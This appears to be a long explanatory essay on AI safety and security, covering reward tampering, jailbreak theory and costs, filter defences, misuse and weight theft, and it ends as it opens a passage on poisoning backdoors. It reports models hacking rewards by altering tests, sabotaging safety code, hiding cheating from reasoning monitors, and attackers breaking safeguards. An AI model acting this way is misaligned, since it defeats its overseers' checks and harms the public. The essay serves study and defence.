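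A reflective agent might also protect itself from its own mistakes. Suppose a genie offers someone a book optimised to convince her that it contains the solution to AI alignment. If she wants the solution, she should distrust the book, because the genie chose it for its power to convince. Similarly, an agent that wants diamonds and knows its judgement is fallible has a reason not to search for whatever plan looks best to it. Turner adds that values need not work well in every situation, since a man who is kind except in one particular house can stay away from that house.

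One critic replied that a reflective agent can arrive at a strange result without looking for errors. Someone who wants to save lives might decide that a person uploaded to a computer is still alive, and devote himself to freezing heads for later uploading. Human values developed in a world without uploads. By the standards of evolution his choice is a bizarre mistake, since an upload has no genes, but he sees it as a clever way to get what he wants. An agent that counted fake diamonds as diamonds would see its choice the same way, and reflection would not correct it, because reflection removes only the errors an agent can recognise.

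A defender of Turner's view answered that an agent trained on real diamonds would look for more of them by studying geology or visiting jewellers. Such searches would find real diamonds much more often than a fake that someone would have to invent. This is plausible for an agent with modest ambitions, but less reassuring for one that looks hard for easier methods, since the fake in the example is the easiest.

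Rohin Shah also doubted that Turner's approach was easier. He thought it unrealistic either to give an agent exactly the right values or to build a perfect overseer, and said it was not obvious which approach would work better in practice. Turner replied that an agent's values do not have to be perfect. In his view, the argument that a small error leads to disaster applies to agents that maximise a grader's score and does not automatically apply to other agents.

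Turner is right that a flawed value function does not by itself create an attacker, since how the agent uses it matters just as much. But the table suggests that even an agent that never searches for errors will sometimes find one by chance. An agent that makes a million decisions a day, each time choosing the best of 10,000 plans, would fail about ten times a day at the example's rate, so it is safe only if such failures are rarer than that or do little damage.

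### Tampering with the reward

*The Hammer and the Nuke*, a blog post, argues that robustness is necessary for alignment but that only one kind of it helps. Let R be the reward for doing a task properly, and ν the amount by which someone has falsified it. Training against an outside attacker looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, that

maximises [ the minimum over ν of R + ν ].

An agent that can falsify its own reward, as AIXI could, has a different problem. It looks for the policy that

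maximises [ the maximum over ν of R + ν ].

An agent that can cope with a falsified reward may still falsify the reward in its own favour, so progress on robustness is not always progress on alignment.

The post's remedy is less convincing. The post recommends policies whose actions do not depend on the state of the reward channel, and claims that an agent following such a policy would have no incentive to tamper with the channel. This does not follow, because an agent that always tries to seize the channel, whatever its state, also meets the condition. The post lists other gaps, including the difficulty of saying which parts of the world make up the reward channel. Even an agent that never tampered could do harm if its designers had chosen the wrong R.

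### Reward hacking in trained language models

Language models trained by reinforcement learning have since made these arguments easier to test. They sometimes learn *reward hacking*, earning a high score in a way their developers did not want. For example, a model told to write a program that passes a set of tests might alter the tests.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 hacked its reward in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks and 30.4% on another. METR thought the difference arose because the model could see the whole scoring function in the second collection. That fits FAR.AI's view that the risk depends on what information the main system has about the helper. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its cheating had followed the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

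The same result partly supports each side of the dispute about planners. A trained model did search for errors in an evaluator, as the people worried about planners would expect. But the evaluator was an external program, and the model could distinguish its solution from what the user wanted, so it had not overrated its own plan by mistake. Making its concept of a good solution more robust would not have helped, because that concept was not guiding its actions.

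MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested what else a model learns when its cheating goes unpunished, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They started with a model trained only to predict text and taught it about ways to cheat on programming tests, for instance by giving it documents describing the cheats. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where the cheats would work. One cheat made a program exit early in a way that the tests counted as a pass.

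The model learned to cheat by exploiting errors in the tests, as the researchers had expected. This also led it to misbehave in ways that earned it no reward, starting at about the same point in training. When the researchers had it work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

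The first result supports the fourth step of FAR.AI's argument and suggests it understates the problem. The second supports Turner, because the researchers improved the model's general behaviour without making the tests any harder to cheat on. But the resulting model still cheated on almost every task, so the improvement did not make exploitable tests harmless. The researchers had taught the model about the cheats and picked tasks that were vulnerable to them, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has these effects.

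*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, also provides evidence for FAR.AI's distinction between helpers that train and helpers that only check. The researchers had one model monitor another's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking, and this worked well as a check. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained for long enough, the monitored model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning.

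### The "malicious ghost"

In early 2023 DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, wrote: "Cybersecurity requires adversarial robustness, intent alignment does not." An AI system has *intent alignment* if it is trying to do what its operators want. DragonGod argued that no "malicious ghost" was looking for weaknesses in alignment methods, and that training was unlikely to create one unless it strongly favoured malice. DragonGod also said it would be dangerous to be wrong about this, and later asked other forum users to explain why powerful systems would need robust safety properties.

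One reply described a tabletop game whose designer plans epic battles. The players discover that, under his rules, bread, garlic and a cheap healing potion make an enormous explosion, and they blow up every enemy, including the final boss. They mean the designer no harm and are only trying to win. Another reply supported DragonGod, pointing out that people get by with values that a clever enough manipulator could subvert, because people don't go looking for ways to subvert their own values.

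DragonGod's sentence is true of intent alignment as a property. A system can be trying to do what its operators want and still fall for a trick, just as a loyal employee can pay a forged invoice. But the sentence is not generally true of the methods developers use to produce intent alignment. A developer who rewards a system for a helper's approval sets up a search for the helper's errors, even if there is no adversary, and the Anthropic experiment shows that such a search can damage the system's intentions as well as its answers.

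The sentence also leaves out attacks that change what a system is trying to do. If a hostile message can turn a helpful model malicious for the rest of a conversation, the model stays well-intentioned only until someone sends that message. A system open to attackers would then need some robustness to stay intent-aligned. Even where intent alignment doesn't require robustness, safety may, because good intentions don't reduce the harm a deceived system does to its victims.

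### Designing for helpers that fail

FAR.AI prefers *fault-tolerant* alignment to robust helpers, mainly because many researchers have already worked on robustness with modest results, while few have tried fault tolerance. The post compares robustness to fixing a program's security flaws, and fault tolerance to limiting what the program can do if someone exploits a flaw. For example, a hijacked calculator app on a well-run computer cannot read the owner's email.

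For alignment, this means keeping the main system and its helpers apart wherever possible. If a helper only audits the main system, the main system should not be able to query it, and developers should not train on its findings. Several helpers of different kinds also protect better than one, since the main system would have to fool all of them to avoid raising an alarm. But an input that fools one model often fools others, so the helpers' failures are not independent, and the main system could also combine tricks aimed at different helpers.

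A reward model cannot be isolated in this way, because the main system has to learn from its scores. Developers can instead limit how hard they optimise, for example by starting with a model that imitates people and using the best of a modest number of its answers. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that this improved a model about as much as reinforcement learning did and kept it closer to its starting point, but drawing a large number of answers takes too much computation.

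Another proposal is to undo what the main system learned from a flawed reward model. After some training, developers would collect human feedback on the main system's behaviour and use it to correct the reward model. They would then restore an earlier saved version of the main system and retrain it with the corrected reward model. The reward model could be wrong about a given trick once, as long as it was not wrong about the same trick again. If the retrained system behaved very differently from the one it replaced, that would also suggest that the replaced system had been exploiting an error. One of the post's writers expected this method to need much more human feedback than ordinary training, and it still depends on people noticing the trick.

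The same approach could apply to the main system. *Plan B*, a talk published by FAR.AI, is about training language models to do less damage if their alignment fails.

Fault tolerance still requires some security. FAR.AI acknowledges in its post that even a system with strictly limited privileges needs some core component that its owners can trust. Developers would have to protect that component from attack, but it could be far smaller and simpler than the AI systems around it.

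## Jailbreaks and the safety of language models, from 2023

Training shapes what a model tries to do, but some users want something else and use jailbreaks to get it. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model that behaves well with ordinary users would also do so when someone sends it the worst possible input. They called this stronger property *adversarial alignment*. No frontier model has clearly had it, so the practical question is whether a model is unsafe if it refuses ordinary harmful requests but complies when jailbroken.

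### What a failed attack proves

Carlini and colleagues ran two automated attacks on three openly available language models. The attacks could change up to 30 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model processes, and they succeeded if the model produced a chosen piece of toxic text. The better attack worked up to 84% of the time against GPT-2, a model not trained to chat or avoid toxic language. It worked at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, whose makers had trained it to avoid such language.

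Attacks scored low against Vicuna, so its training looked like a good defence. To check, the researchers tested leading attacks on problems where a brute-force search had already found a successful input. The attacks failed to find these inputs, so the low score could just as well have come from weak attacks as from a strong model.

The researchers had much more success with models that accept images as well as text. The gradient methods that work on image classifiers suit images because a pixel's colour can change by a tiny amount, whereas one word cannot change slightly into another. By altering a picture, they could make these models behave in ways that training had discouraged. They conjectured that better attacks on text would give the same control over models that accept only text.

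"Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" (2023) counted toxic words because a program can do that automatically and a swear word does little harm. The paper also noted that some alignment researchers expect advanced models to endanger humanity. If they are right, it said, an attack that misaligned such a model even once would be devastating.

### How a long prompt revives a rare behaviour

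Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it altogether, some prompts can still elicit it.

They treat a model as a mixture of two components, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly. Before anyone types a prompt, the bad component has a small weight α, so the probability P of any piece of text is

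P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊,

where P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the bad and good components would give it. A prompt changes the weights. The mixture behaves like a reader working out which of two authors wrote a page. Each sentence that the bad component is more likely to produce counts as evidence for that component and increases its share of what comes next.

Let β be the average strength of that evidence per sentence, in *nats*, the units of the natural logarithm. One sentence carrying 0.5 nats multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. After n such sentences, the odds of the bad component against the good one are roughly

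α ÷ (1 − α) × e^(βn).

Suppose that the bad tendency starts at one in a million and that each sentence carries 0.5 nats.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | about 1 in 6,700 |
| 20 | 2% |
| 28 | 55% |
| 40 | 99.8% |

The odds become even when n reaches ln(1/α) ÷ β, which is 13.8 ÷ 0.5, or about 28 sentences. Because n depends on the logarithm of α, training does little to help the defender. If training made the tendency a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, the attacker would need only about 14 more sentences.

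The theorem itself guarantees more than even odds. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). To bring the model's average score within ε of the worst that the bad component is sure to reach, a prompt of this length is enough:

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) ÷ β.

With ε at 0.1, the example needs about 35 sentences. Other common precautions lengthen the prompt but don't prevent the attack. If the developer puts good instructions at the start of every conversation, the attacker has to add text in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to outweigh those as well. If the developer generates 100 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs about nine more sentences.

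Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from Meta. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for the bad component. The original model began behaving badly after about three sentences, because each sentence carried far more evidence than in the example above. They estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before safety training. They conjecture that such training makes a bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, and so easier to trigger. The behaviours they tested were mild, such as being disagreeable.

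The proof assumes that α is above zero, which is hard to deny for a model trained on the internet. It also assumes that the bad component stays bad whatever text it is given, and that the two components remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. A real model could break the last two assumptions if it had learned to treat a long run of hostile text as a sign of attack and to refuse more firmly.

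The theorem also covers only the model, and developers can add a filter that withholds the model's answer. The formula gives some reason for optimism about filters, because by the 28th sentence the prompt in the example is about 1.2 million times more likely to have come from the bad component than from the good one. A filter that could measure this ratio would have very strong grounds to intervene. Real filters can only estimate something like it, and they must also let through similar text from novelists and safety researchers.

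### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, including filters. For each defence, they chose whichever of four general methods of attack they expected to work best. The first followed gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to propose successful attacks. The third was a search that repeatedly rewrote its most promising attempts. The fourth was an online competition with over 500 human participants.

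| Kind of defence | Number tested | Results of the adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protective wording added to the prompt | 3 | Success rates above 95% against all three |
| Further training on known attacks | 3 | Success rates of 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | 4 | Above 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
| A secret check that the attacker is assumed not to know | 2 | 95% against one once the attacker knew how it worked; the other also failed |

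Each row combines different tests, so the table does not show which kind of defence is best. Several of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection rather than jailbreaks.

Nasr and colleagues allowed the attackers a large amount of computing power, and the search against the filters had access to each filter's confidence. They say they wanted to learn whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours should not count as truly secure.

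That is a fair test of a paper that reports almost no successful attacks. It is less useful for judging safety, because many people who would misuse a model lack a cluster of processors or the skill to use one. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attackers. Whether that is enough depends on the resources an attack requires, which they left out of their experiments.

### The rising price of a jailbreak

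Anthropic has spent several years trying to make jailbreaks harder with filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. The researchers wrote a "constitution" that lists harmful and acceptable kinds of content, then used it to generate training examples for two filters. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. This system required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real queries, which limited its practical use.

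Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses in that design and replaced it in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. An answer can seem harmless without its question, so their new filter checks the two together. To save money, they put a *probe* in front of it, a simple calculation that checks the model's internal signals for signs of harmful content. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full filter. The mistakes of the probe and the full filter are also more independent of each other than those of two ordinary filters. Protection layers lose this independence when they share a network.

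Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A *high-risk* flaw let testers get answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws that answered all eight | Computing overhead, relative to the earlier filters |
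|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% |
| A cheap filter, then a full one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% |
| A probe, then a full filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% |

An estimated 1,736 hours of testing revealed one high-risk flaw in the last system, and that flaw took 30 hours to find. The system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic.

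The saving in computation is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so. At the failure rate of the earlier filters, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk flaws on average. If the attempts were independent, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The zero in the third row also calls for caution, because experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

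A jailbreak can also make the model perform worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of a kind that the earlier filters were vulnerable to, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The difference between the two worried them because it suggested that attackers could find a method that reduces the model's ability less.

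Tests by outsiders also show that jailbreaks are taking longer to find. In late 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. The time rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The experts could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

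The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. Each attack combined publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biological weapons. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it estimates that finding one for either model would cost more than $14,200.

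This is only a lower bound, and it applies to old techniques. Someone with a new technique might pay less. But the comparison between companies is striking, because all four models faced the same search. It also shows the limits of what one careful company can achieve, since someone whom Fable 5 refuses can take the same request to Grok. For any task that both models can do, the price that matters is the price of jailbreaking Grok.

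### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Earlier that summer, a US government order prompted by a single jailbreak had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that the company, two governments and several private organisations had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch on 9 June. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Then researchers at Amazon reported a narrower way past some of the cybersecurity safeguards. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to block all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone until 1 July.

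With the jailbreak, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, although it investigated jointly with the government. If the finding is right, the safeguard's failure put the public in almost no additional danger.

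Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests. The filter also rejects more harmless programming requests, a common complaint even before the suspension. The company concedes that making any model fully immune to jailbreaks is "probably impossible" and argues that developers could release almost no frontier models if every isolated jailbreak led to a withdrawal. AISI's results support this argument, since a rule against breakable safeguards would have banned every system AISI had tested.

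Companies and governments therefore need a way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released the first version of a common severity scale for jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

### Misuse that needs no jailbreak

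Anthropic defended Fable 5 by comparing what attackers could do with the model to what they could already do without it. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended that comparison two years earlier in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), as part of a broader argument against looking for safety inside the model.

Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to lure someone to a malicious web page. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Disinformation raises the same difficulty, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask questions about ordinary biology.

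Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong where the harm would happen. Email scanners and lists of malicious sites stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which they think models should refuse to produce because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also want developers to estimate a model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other tools. In earlier work with colleagues, they judged the marginal risk of openly released models to be low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities but substantial for sexual images of people who had not consented.

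Most of this argument is not about jailbreaks, which the essay sets aside as potentially fixable. It shows that even unbreakable refusals would not be sufficient for safety, since plenty of misuse involves nothing that a model could sensibly refuse. Marginal risk, however, bears on whether such refusals are necessary. If a model's forbidden answer is no better than what a search engine or another model would provide, the safeguard prevents little harm. This seems to have been true of the jailbreak that Amazon reported.

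Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some precautions work best in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. This is hard to dispute, and the exceptions in the original essay already partly reflect it. That essay is also a weaker challenge to the claim that safety requires security than its title suggests, because an email scanner is a defence against attackers too, and somebody still has to provide that security.

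### The growth in what a jailbreak releases

Marginal risk also changes as models improve. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, the best models could do little that a determined person could not do without them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in early 2024 and about half by the time of the report.

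Progress since then has been faster than AISI expected. It spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

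AISI tested the OpenAI models without the public versions' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the results roughly indicate what an attacker could do after a complete jailbreak. Jailbreaking GPT-5.6 Sol would not have enabled an attacker to take over this network, but jailbreaking either of the newer models might, so the same safeguard failure has become much more dangerous within one family of models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down".

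The network in AISI's test had no human defenders, so the test does not show that downstream defences would fail. The advice that followed was largely about those defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor had said testers should watch for a model that could automate a complex cyberattack from start to finish, and AISI's result comes close to that warning sign. The result is weaker evidence about other dangers, such as biological weapons, where an attacker still needs a laboratory and materials.

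Marginal risk has another weakness as a standard for release. The first model with a dangerous ability adds a lot of risk, but the fifth adds little because attackers can already use the other four. Each later developer can therefore truthfully say that its model makes hardly any difference. If they all release on that basis, attackers have five models to choose from, and no single developer can take the ability away from them by improving its safeguards.

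### How high a price is enough

Computer security has long dealt with defences that attackers can break with enough resources. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) conclude from this that defenders cannot stay ahead while new attacks take far fewer resources than new defences. They report that for 22 months, one simple phrase could override the instructions businesses gave to OpenAI's leading models. They expected attackers to keep winning until developers found better designs. The time and money testers now need to find jailbreaks suggest that some developers have begun to narrow the gap, mostly by adding filters outside the model.

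Williams-King and colleagues want systems whose failure would be catastrophic to have guarantees backed by formal methods, meaning mathematical proof. They show how expensive it is even to approach perfection. Professional software typically has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines of code. NASA spends about $30 million a year on one 400,000-line program to reduce that to 0.01, which would still leave about four bugs in the program. No developer can prove that a chatbot will never give a harmful answer, because nobody can define a harmful answer exactly.

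A more realistic standard is that finding a jailbreak should cost at least as much as an attacker expects to gain from using it, so that the attack isn't worthwhile. For petty fraud, where the gain is small, a safeguard that costs thousands of dollars to break may be enough.

Attackers can share a jailbreak once somebody has found it. If it costs C to find and K people split the cost, each pays only C ÷ K, so a $14,200 jailbreak shared among 1,000 people costs them $14.20 each. The developer therefore has to keep C large and also keep K small, which it can do by noticing and blocking new jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic now has a team that watches around the clock for reports of jailbreaks, and it pays outside researchers to send them in. Blocking a jailbreak quickly helps less when one use is enough to cause the harm.

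The hardest case is an attacker who wants to kill many people. For such an attacker, V is not a sum of money, and a well-funded group might pay far more than $14,200 or spend far longer than 30 hours. A state could pay almost anything, but it can also hire its own experts, so a jailbroken model may help it less. Safeguards matter most against people who have the resources to break them but lack the expertise to carry out an attack without the model.

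If even one successful attack would be unacceptable, an attack has to require more resources than such people could have. Good cryptography meets that standard, but the safeguards of language models fall far short of it. For abilities this dangerous, a developer cannot rely on safeguards alone and has to limit who can attack them. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the model behind Fable 5, only to a small number of vetted organisations.

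Safety therefore requires safeguards that take more resources to break than the attackers in question can or will spend, but it does not in general require unbreakable ones. Safeguards need to be harder to break as the worst thing the model can do becomes more harmful, so a developer who keeps the same safeguards while its models improve is making its product less safe, even if no jailbreak gets any easier. These safeguards also constrain only people who reach the model through its developer, because anyone who holds the weights can run it without the filters.

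## Stolen weights and poisoned data, from 2024

Lahav and Nevo argue that safety requires security because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train away any remaining refusals.

Theft is tempting because running a model costs far less than making one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and four colleagues for the research organisation RAND, cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a thief with $1,000 could generate at least 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. Once a model's weights leak, the owner also cannot make them secret again, and by 2024 this had happened to at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time.

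Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework for governments, counts the theft or malicious alteration of weights as a "critical safety incident" in its own right. Theft doesn't obviously make the original system unsafe, since the developer's copy may go on serving customers harmlessly while somebody uses a stolen one to build a weapon. The classification is still reasonable where a thief could do serious damage, because the developer made the dangerous model and was in the best position to guard it.

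### RAND's five levels

The RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from governments, security companies and AI developers, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These range from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover. The researchers then estimated how likely five categories of attacker were to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company, and defined a security level to match each category.

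| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop | Examples of the precautions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack indiscriminately | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
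| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

If each layer of defence stopped nine intruders in ten, and the layers failed independently, two layers would let through one intruder in 100 and eight would let through one in 100 million. But an employee who administers several layers could defeat them together. Spending more on one kind of defence also does not make up for neglecting another, since even excellent software security is little help against somebody who bribes a technician.

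Defenders have an unusual advantage in protecting a frontier model's weights, which fill terabytes and can't be memorised like a password. If a model takes up one terabyte and the hardware lets out only one megabyte per second, copying the model would take a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, which gives the owner time to notice. But if the company runs the model on 100 machines, each with its own limit, an intruder who controlled them all could copy a different hundredth from each and finish in under three hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate use.

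The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some believed the precautions for SL3 would keep out everybody, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a leading state. The public record cannot settle this because, according to many of the government experts, most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nevo gives a historical reason for pessimism. In 1985 a researcher showed that an eavesdropper could recover information from a computer's electromagnetic emissions. Most people had not known this was possible, but many states had been doing it since the Second World War. States may have similar secret methods now, though outsiders cannot tell how good they are.

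RAND concluded in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible", and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Specialists have since begun writing detailed requirements for that level in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

Even if the weights were perfectly protected, others could obtain a similar model. One way is *distillation*, training a new model on the answers of an existing one, which requires only ordinary access. Nevo mentioned OpenAI's claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. Research methods are even harder to guard, since, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out, an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. A rival with the right methods and enough computing power could then train a comparable model without any safeguards. Guarding the weights delays such rivals but may not stop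 them.

### Where the companies stood in 2026

Companies rarely publish the security level they have reached. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside analysis, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to attacks by states. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Unauthorised use of a model is less dangerous than theft of its weights, but RAND also lists suppliers as a route to stealing weights.

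In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of October 2026, Anthropic says it hopes its models are highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal the weights, but it cannot promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Most of that effort went into finding out how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and less went into physical security to match.

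The roadmap also covers tampering. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs really come from a specific set of weights. This check could reveal that somebody had substituted an altered model, but it would not reveal a theft.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security of roughly SL4 across the industry once models pass either of two thresholds. The first is when models can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The second is when they can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic thinks its own systems could plausibly reach the second threshold in early 2027. But it does not commit to meeting the recommendation on its own, arguing that if one careful developer paused, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

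Zvi's objection to an earlier edition, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was that if the recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that does less is by definition not doing enough. Anthropic's argument explains why it won't act alone but doesn't answer this objection, because a problem that no company can solve by itself can still leave every company's models unsafe.

SL4 may also be too low for its purpose. Under the policy, developers should show that theft would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even from groups backed by leading states. RAND defines SL4 by states' standard operations, but a model that could automate AI research might well become a top priority for them. Anthropic also allows for calibrating security to the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers would then need less protection from rival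 states that had joined such a regime, though somebody would have to verify that those states kept to it.

### Whether security comes first

Shortly before the US administration changed in January 2025, Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, gave four reasons for prioritizing security. He used "security" to mean that nobody can steal or tamper with a system, and "safety" to mean, roughly, the absence of accidents.

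His argument from timing is that companies were years away from stopping well-resourced states from stealing weights, while AI was improving greatly within a single year. The 2026 evidence mostly supports him, since the outside estimate is still only SL3 and Anthropic expects models with much greater strategic importance soon. The urgency depends on what a thief could do with the weights. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, four leading developers have said that their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. To prevent that harm, a company must keep its weights from extremists, and SL3 might be enough. Protection against states matters because a state could do harm with the model itself or lose its copy to somebody else.

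Brundage also argues that security takes precedence conceptually, because nobody can govern a technology that "won't sit in one place" or control one that outsiders keep altering. In *Security-First AI*, Tallam (2025) argues more broadly that security is the foundation of safety, transparency and accountability. Both are right that later safety work is fragile without security, but this does not show that developers should do the security work first. If training has given a model a dangerous hidden goal, securing the model will preserve that goal too. Developers need to finish both kinds of work before they deploy a dangerous model, and Brundage himself says that in reality people should pursue them together.

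His third ground is incentives. A company may never discover a theft, or may keep it quiet, and other people bear much of the harm. Suppose a theft would cost a company $200 million and the rest of the world $2 billion. Spending $500 million to prevent it would be worthwhile for the world but not for the company. Companies have commercial reasons to protect expensive weights, but mainly from thieves who would compete with them. A developer would lose few customers to a terrorist who never sells access to the model. Anthropic's refusal to promise SL4 unilaterally also fits Brundage's view that no company wants to slow down first.

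The fourth ground is that some security work is physical. Brundage expects AI to speed up safety research more than the construction of secure chips and data centres or the vetting of staff. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. Its automated system for finding flaws in its biological weapons filters matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days where people had taken weeks or months. Physical security received less attention, and in October the company added new goals for it. However, much security work is finding flaws in software, which AI can also speed up. Brundage's argument also assumes that researchers can trust an AI system to help make its successor safer, which requires some of the safety problem to be solved already. Slow construction is a good reason to start building now, but a weaker reason to rank safety second.

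### How training can remove safeguards

A model learns to refuse requests through training that adjusts its weights, so anyone who can train the model further can adjust them again. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a covert form of this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

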